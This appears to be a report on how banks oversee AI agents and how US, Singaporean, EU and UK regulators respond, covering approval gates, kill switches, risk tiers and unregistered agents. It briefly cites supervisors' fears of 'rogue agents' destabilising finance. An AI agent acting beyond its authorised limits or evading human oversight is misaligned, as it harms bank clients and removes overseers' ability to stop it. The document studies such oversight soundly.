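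Anthropic also compares its data with an estimate by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half of the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The typical turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, since one measures how hard a task is for a person and the other how long the agent runs. No bank would let an agent open accounts with a 50% success rate, so there is a good reason for some of the unused autonomy. But agents have improved greatly since early 2026, so the amount of unused autonomy may have grown.

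Surveys also show caution. Nearly two thirds of McKinsey's respondents named security and risk as the main barrier to scaling agents, well ahead of regulation or technical limits. IT Finanzmagazin's *Finanzinstitute setzen bei Agentic AI auf menschliche Kontrolle* (2026) reports on an HRI study that found human control remains important where banks and insurers use agents. Forrester describes a "trust tax", the cost of logging every autonomous action so that the company can defend it to an auditor, and considers this cost too high at present. It recommends starting with limited tasks behind approval gates and allowing more autonomy only as the controls are shown to work.

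Both views can be right about the same company. A bank may pay people to approve thousands of address repairs that are almost never wrong, while an unregistered agent reads client files in another department. The bank's average maturity score would show neither problem. On present evidence, excessive caution seems more likely in official projects, which have an owner, a log and a review board, and lagging controls more likely among agents that employees build or bring in themselves. Managers who answer surveys know least about those agents.

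### Data that could settle the question

Companies would have to count the consequential actions their agents take, such as releasing payments, opening accounts and messaging clients. For each kind, they would record how many went ahead without approval at the time, and how many of those came from an agent with a named owner and a complete log. If unapproved actions grew quickly and most had no named owner, there would be a strong case that controls are lagging.

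Incident figures also need to account for how many actions agents take. The share of organisations that report an AI incident has stayed at roughly 8 percent, but this can't show whether agents have become safer. Suppose a bank's agents make 100,000 payments in one year with two incidents, and 500,000 the next year with four. The bank reports "an incident" in both years and its number of incidents doubles, but the rate falls from 2 to 0.8 per 100,000 payments. The bank may also have noticed a smaller share of its mistakes in the second year. To find out, someone would have to examine a random sample of payments that looked fine.

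Unregistered agents won't appear in any of these counts. A bank can look for them by searching its systems for logins and access keys that appear to be used by programs, then asking who owns each one. This would tell the bank more than asking managers about unapproved agents, because managers who know little about the agents in use may report that there are none.

A company can measure how much reviewer time it takes to prevent one mistake. Suppose a bank's agent repairs 10,000 payment addresses. The bank sends a random half to reviewers as usual and releases the other half without review. Analysts later check all 10,000 and find 5 wrong repairs in the reviewed half and 25 in the other, so the reviewers prevented about 20 mistakes. At one minute per repair, the reviews took about 83 hours, or roughly four hours for each mistake prevented.

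If a wrong address only means that the payment gets stuck again, four hours of review is probably too much, and the bank could drop the review or check a sample. The review is worth four hours if a mistake can send money to the wrong bank. Each workflow needs its own trial, and for some workflows no trial will produce results quickly. A bank learns within days that a payment is stuck, but it may take years to learn that an agent approved a money launderer.

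## How bank supervisors have responded

Bank supervisors can demand records that surveys lack, such as an agent's logs or the name of the person responsible for it. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise state-chartered banks together with the states. In April 2026 the three agencies left AI agents out of their new guidance on testing models, but by June examiners were asking banks about AI. In November the OCC published a framework to help examiners ask these questions.

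### What the April guidance left out

Banks call the testing, approval and monitoring of their quantitative models **model risk management**. From 2011, American banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote it after the financial crisis, in which many banks had trusted models that underestimated their losses. A bank was supposed to check that a model's design made sense, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with what happened. Someone independent of the model's developers had to be able to challenge it.

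The three agencies replaced this guidance on April 17, 2026. The new version, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13, keeps most of these ideas but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the guidance will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on how to apply model risk principles to anti-money-laundering systems. They promised that "in the near future" they would issue a request for information about banks' use of AI.

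The new guidance defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce quantitative estimates. In the tile importer's file, this covers a statistical program that estimates the client's risk of money laundering. It doesn't cover the code that multiplies the two ownership percentages, because that is simple arithmetic. It also doesn't cover the agent that reads the percentages from a scanned shareholder list, even though misreading the 70 percent figure would make both programs' results wrong.

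### What the exclusion changed

The exclusion has limited legal effect because the guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not complying. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains that supervisors will criticise a bank only when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a violation of law.

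The agencies still expect banks to have controls on the agents they run. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* quotes a footnote in which the agencies say they expect a bank's own risk management to determine the controls on any tool that the guidance doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents remain subject to the same general expectations as a bank's other activities.

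The law still requires banks to operate safely, identify their clients and screen them against sanctions lists. It also bars them from discriminating in lending and requires them to give reasons when they refuse consumer credit. A bank that opens an account for a sanctioned company can face a penalty whether an analyst or an AI agent missed the name. The 2021 statement had explained how much freedom banks had in testing the systems they use to meet these duties, but it had not created the duties themselves.

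After April, banks and examiners lacked a common standard for showing that an agent works well enough. Suppose one bank tests its onboarding agent on 300 files, another uses 30, and a third relies on the vendor's demonstration. An examiner may well think the third bank careless. But regulators have traditionally defined an unsafe practice as one that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and a departure is hard to prove when nobody has agreed on the standards. The examiner may have to wait until the agent causes harm, which testing is supposed to prevent. The Agent Reliability Profile is one proposal for a common standard.

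### The agencies' reason and the critics' answer

The agencies excluded the technology because it is new and changes quickly. The concern is reasonable, because if a bank takes four months to fully validate a model and the vendor changes it every two months, the bank will never finish testing the version it uses. The American Bankers Association, which represents the industry, welcomed the new guidance because it left room for responsible innovation.

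*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an essay in American Banker, agrees that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models and was slowing down careful projects. But it objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents and who challenges the results, so the bank has to work out for itself what a good answer is.

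The essay also points out that SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and an independent validator. When several agents work in a chain, each uses the previous one's output, so an error may have no obvious owner. One question in the essay is whether a bank could name the person accountable for every agent in its critical processes without having to call someone to find out. BNY could probably do this for its digital employees, which all have a human manager, but it would be harder for the custom agents that more than a third of its staff have built.

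A bank may also bear more of the cost of an error than its managers expect. According to the same essay, vendors' contracts cap their liability at twelve months of fees, and since January insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. If a bank paid a vendor $300,000 a year and the agent caused a $2 million loss, the bank could recover at most $300,000 from the vendor and might recover nothing from its insurer.

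The critics have the better argument on logs, access rights and named owners, which a bank needs whichever model it uses. Rapid change is a good reason not to prescribe a particular test, which might be useless within a year, but a weaker reason to give no guidance on these basics. The agencies could have issued a short list of them and left the choice of tests to the banks.

### What examiners and the states did next

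Less than two months after the April guidance, Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reported that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including lending, client checks and sanctions screening. Examiners also asked about "kill switches", vendors and their subcontractors, the protection of client data, and plans for when a system fails. One source said AI came up in every bank examination.

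Three anonymous people gave this account, and neither agency confirmed it. But it fits the critics' prediction, since examiners were asking detailed questions without prescribing the answers. A bank with no way to shut down its payment agent would therefore have learned during the examination that being able to do so mattered.

The promised request for information would let banks and others comment before the agencies decide what to do, but it would not impose any rules. On July 9, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and there is no clear sign that the agencies have issued it since.

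State supervisors followed in September, when their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Pape (2026) notes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. Most of these are small, while the largest US banks mostly have national charters. But the main banks of BNY and Goldman Sachs have New York charters, so the state and the Federal Reserve supervise them, not the OCC.

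A week after the playbook came out, state attorneys general sent Congress a letter warning that AI threatens the financial system. According to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), they want Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. The letter creates no duties for banks, but they have a reason to take it seriously because attorneys general can sue companies under their states' consumer laws.

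Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, is less worried about the lack of new rules. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

By October, supervisors were asking about more than the risk that an agent might misjudge a client. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and two other top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether they used Chinese technology and could control increasingly autonomous systems. Some of the people interviewed feared that cyberattacks or rogue agents could undermine the stability of the financial system.

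### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin issued on November 4, announced a framework for examining how banks use AI in their ordinary business. James Gallagher, the OCC's chief national bank examiner, signed both this bulletin and the April one. This time the OCC acted without the other two federal agencies.

The name is misleading because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. The OCC takes "Super Intelligence" from an executive order of September 2026 and uses it for everything that the government used to call artificial intelligence, along with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore includes even an agent that corrects country codes. In practice the framework is mainly about generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance applies to the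 others. The OCC discloses that it prepared the text with the help of AI and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

The OCC's framework creates no new duties. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Banks will probably do so anyway to prepare for examinations. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), similarly advises clients that the framework shows what examiners may consider.

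The framework's sixteen components fall under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Under purpose, for example, a bank may document what an agent is and isn't designed to do, who can start it, which data and systems it can use, and when a person must review or suspend it. This is close to what Hsu and colleagues call an operating boundary, but documenting it is optional.

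Examiners shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an agent wrongly refuses a loan, for instance, the bank should handle it as a credit and compliance problem, so that people who understand lending look at the case. The drawback is that if one agent misreads documents in onboarding, lending and payments, each department may see only a small problem, and somebody has to notice the common cause. The OCC does not ask for a combined total of AI risk, although it hopes the framework will help banks see how such problems spread.

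### How the framework would rank two agents

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. The OCC bases the tiers on what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it, not on how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

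Morrison Foerster's summary lists more detailed factors. The table applies some of them to an onboarding agent that prepares files for an analyst's approval, and to a payment agent that pays suppliers up to $5,000 without approval.

| Factor | Onboarding agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | A criminal gets an account, or an honest business can't open one | The wrong person gets the money |
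| Reversibility | The bank can close the account but can't undo every payment already made through it | The bank may be unable to recover the money |
| Autonomy | An analyst approves each entry | Nobody approves payments below the limit |
| Data | Passports, ownership and sources of wealth | Invoices and account numbers |
| Permissions | Can read documents and draft the file | Can move money |
| Explainability | The bank may have to explain a refusal or a missed owner | Software can compare the payment with an order and a confirmed account |
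| Dependence of other systems | Sanctions screening and the risk rating use its list of owners | The company's accounts and cash forecast use its payments |

The payment agent belongs in a higher tier because it can move money on its own and its mistakes are hard to reverse. The onboarding agent handles more sensitive data, and other checks depend on its work, but the analyst can stop its errors before they take effect. If the bank removed the analyst, the onboarding agent would probably move up to a similar tier, even with the same model and tools.

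This ranking could change if the bank also capped the daily total at $20,000 and allowed payments only to confirmed accounts. The payment agent could then do less harm than an onboarding agent that let in a money launderer.

Taking human oversight into account is sensible, but it gives banks an incentive to add a reviewer in name only. An examiner can detect this by comparing logged approval times with the length of the documents.

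### People in and on the loop

The framework separates two kinds of human control. With a **human in the loop**, a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a **human on the loop**, a person monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Morrison Foerster says a bank can choose how closely to involve people based on the possible consequences, the agent's autonomy, the volume of work and whether mistakes are reversible.

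In payments, the practical ability to intervene is hard to ensure, because an employee often spots a wrong payment too late to stop it. A bank can give her time by delaying payments. If an agent submitted a payment every 30 seconds and the software held each one for an hour, about 120 would be waiting at any time, and she could cancel any of them. She would still have to recognise the wrong one, so the software should list payments to new accounts or of unusual amounts first.

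An hour's delay would make little difference to most supplier invoices, but it would defeat the purpose of an instant payment. The bank therefore needs software that enforces limits before an instant payment goes out.

### Testing agents and stopping them

Under the framework, a bank can base the amount, frequency and independence of testing on how important the use is. Some model risk principles can also be useful for agents, according to the framework, if the bank adapts them to systems that change often and don't always give the same answer. To this extent, the OCC has brought back for agents some of what the April guidance left out.

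The OCC's guidance still doesn't specify whether 300 test files are enough for an onboarding agent, or how many attempts in a row the agent should get right. The OCC sets no required standards, so two examiners could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same bank. This flexibility makes sense for a small bank that uses an agent to sort its mail, but it is less helpful to a large bank that wants to know, before spending a year on a project, whether its tests will satisfy the examiner.

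Under the framework, a bank's monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. This is appropriate for payment agents because good average performance can hide a rare but dangerous mistake.

For more powerful agents, a bank may also document and test how it would detect a failure, suspend the agent, continue the work and repair the damage. Examiners had already asked about kill switches in June, but a switch is useful only if the bank can manage without the agent. If a bank receives 400 applications a day and an analyst can process eight, it would need 50 analysts to do the work by hand. With only ten, it would add 320 applications to the backlog each day, or 1,600 in a working week, and a manager facing that backlog will hesitate to use the switch. An examiner could test whether the bank can manage by asking it to turn the agent off for a day.

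The resilience component also covers agents that don't belong to the bank. A customer's shopping assistant might log in to an account or phone the bank's call centre, and thousands of copies could do so at once after a software update. The bank can't inspect or retrain these agents, so it has to decide what they may do through its website and phone lines. Whether the bank or the customer pays for an unwanted transfer depends on the payment rules, which the framework doesn't change.

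### Singapore's advice for agents

Singapore has gone further than the United States in writing advice specifically about agents. Its digital regulator, IMDA, has a voluntary framework for agentic AI that applies to companies in every sector. IMDA asks them to assess an agent's risks and limit its powers beforehand, keep people accountable, use technical controls, and tell users what the agent can do and what remains their responsibility.

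In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and bank supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions that expressly cover generative AI and agents. An institution would keep an inventory of its AI systems and judge each by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. The consultation ran until the end of January 2026, and the draft gives institutions a year to adjust after MAS issues the final version, so the transition could not end before 2027.

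MAS guidelines aren't legally binding, but how well a bank follows them can affect the regulator's view of the bank's risk. They therefore carry more weight than the American guidance from April, under which failing to comply does not by itself bring criticism. The MAS guidelines are also broad enough to cover an agent like the one DBS uses for credit memos. The agent makes no decisions, but the bank may rely on it heavily, and MAS would count that reliance towards the agent's risk.

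### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their purpose. A system that assesses individuals' creditworthiness or gives them a credit score is high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud. The company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. A bank that uses such a credit system must assign competent people to oversee it and keep the logs for at least six months. Before first using the system, the bank must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

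The act requires developers to make it possible for the people who oversee a high-risk system to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust such a system too much. The experiments with recruiters and job candidates suggest that awareness alone won't be enough, so a bank would do well to change the order of the review too.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027, because companies were still waiting for technical standards explaining how to comply. Systems already in use on that date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. An agent may soon lose this exemption because its model, instructions and tools tend to change often. EU data protection law, the basis for the SCHUFA ruling, applies in the meantime.

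Because the act focuses on purpose, its results differ sharply from the OCC's. An agent that scores a self-employed plumber's credit is high-risk in Europe, but one that assesses a large shipping company usually isn't, because the rule protects individuals. An agent that pays suppliers isn't high-risk either, even if it can move millions, whereas the OCC would look first at that power. Europe deals with that danger through its payment rules and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which since January 2025 has required financial firms to manage failures of their computer systems and technology suppliers.

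A European company can tell fairly early whether a credit agent is high-risk, but the list of high-risk uses may omit a dangerous one that lawmakers did not foresee. The OCC's approach can cover a new kind of agent immediately, but the result depends on the judgement of the bank and its examiner.

### British regulators rely on existing rules

In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, applies its existing requirements to AI. The country has chosen not to write special AI rules for finance. Under the Consumer Duty, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, whether a person or an AI agent serves them. Under the senior managers regime, individuals are personally accountable for defined parts of a bank and must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in them.

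This partly answers the American critics' question about who is responsible. If a payment agent causes a breach, the regulator can ask the senior manager for operations what she did to prevent it. But the regime doesn't require a separate manager for AI, and an agent that reads client files, rates risks and sends payments may fall under several managers. A bank should decide in advance which of them can stop the agent.

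Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), also has model risk principles, which have applied since 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The PRA defines a model more broadly than the American agencies do and includes models with qualitative output, so a language model that recommends a client's risk rating could well qualify. These banks therefore have a testing standard to start from, although the PRA wrote it mainly with conventional models in mind.

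The House of Commons Treasury Committee doubts that existing rules are enough. In January 2026 it criticised the regulators' "wait and see" approach and urged the FCA to explain, by the end of the year, how its consumer rules and the duties of senior managers apply to AI. Regulators can reply that broad rules cover agents however the technology develops. The committee's concern is practical, because a manager who has to take reasonable steps needs some idea of what the regulator will consider reasonable.

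Anand and colleagues report that, outside these rules, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are also pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, because both fear that AI could disrupt markets sooner than they had expected.

### One bank under several systems

The table compares how the four systems treat two agents, one that scores a consumer's credit and one that pays suppliers.

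| Place | Legal force of the AI-specific text | Agent that scores a consumer's credit | Agent that pays suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (OCC) | None by itself, though general duties apply | Fair-lending law, and closer examination if an error could cause serious harm | Closer examination because it can move money |
| Singapore | Voluntary framework, and proposed guidelines that could affect the regulator's view of a bank | Judged by impact, complexity and reliance | Judged in the same way |
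| European Union | Binding law | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Not high-risk, but payment and resilience rules apply |
| United Kingdom | No special AI rules for finance | Consumer Duty and accountable senior managers | Payment rules and accountable senior managers |

A large international bank may use the same agent in all four places. The regulators are all likely to ask what the agent is allowed to do, who answers for it, how the bank tests it and how people can stop it, so much of the content would overlap if the bank kept a separate file for each. A single set of records would avoid that duplication and expose contradictions, for example if the London office described an agent as an assistant while the New York log showed that it released payments by itself.
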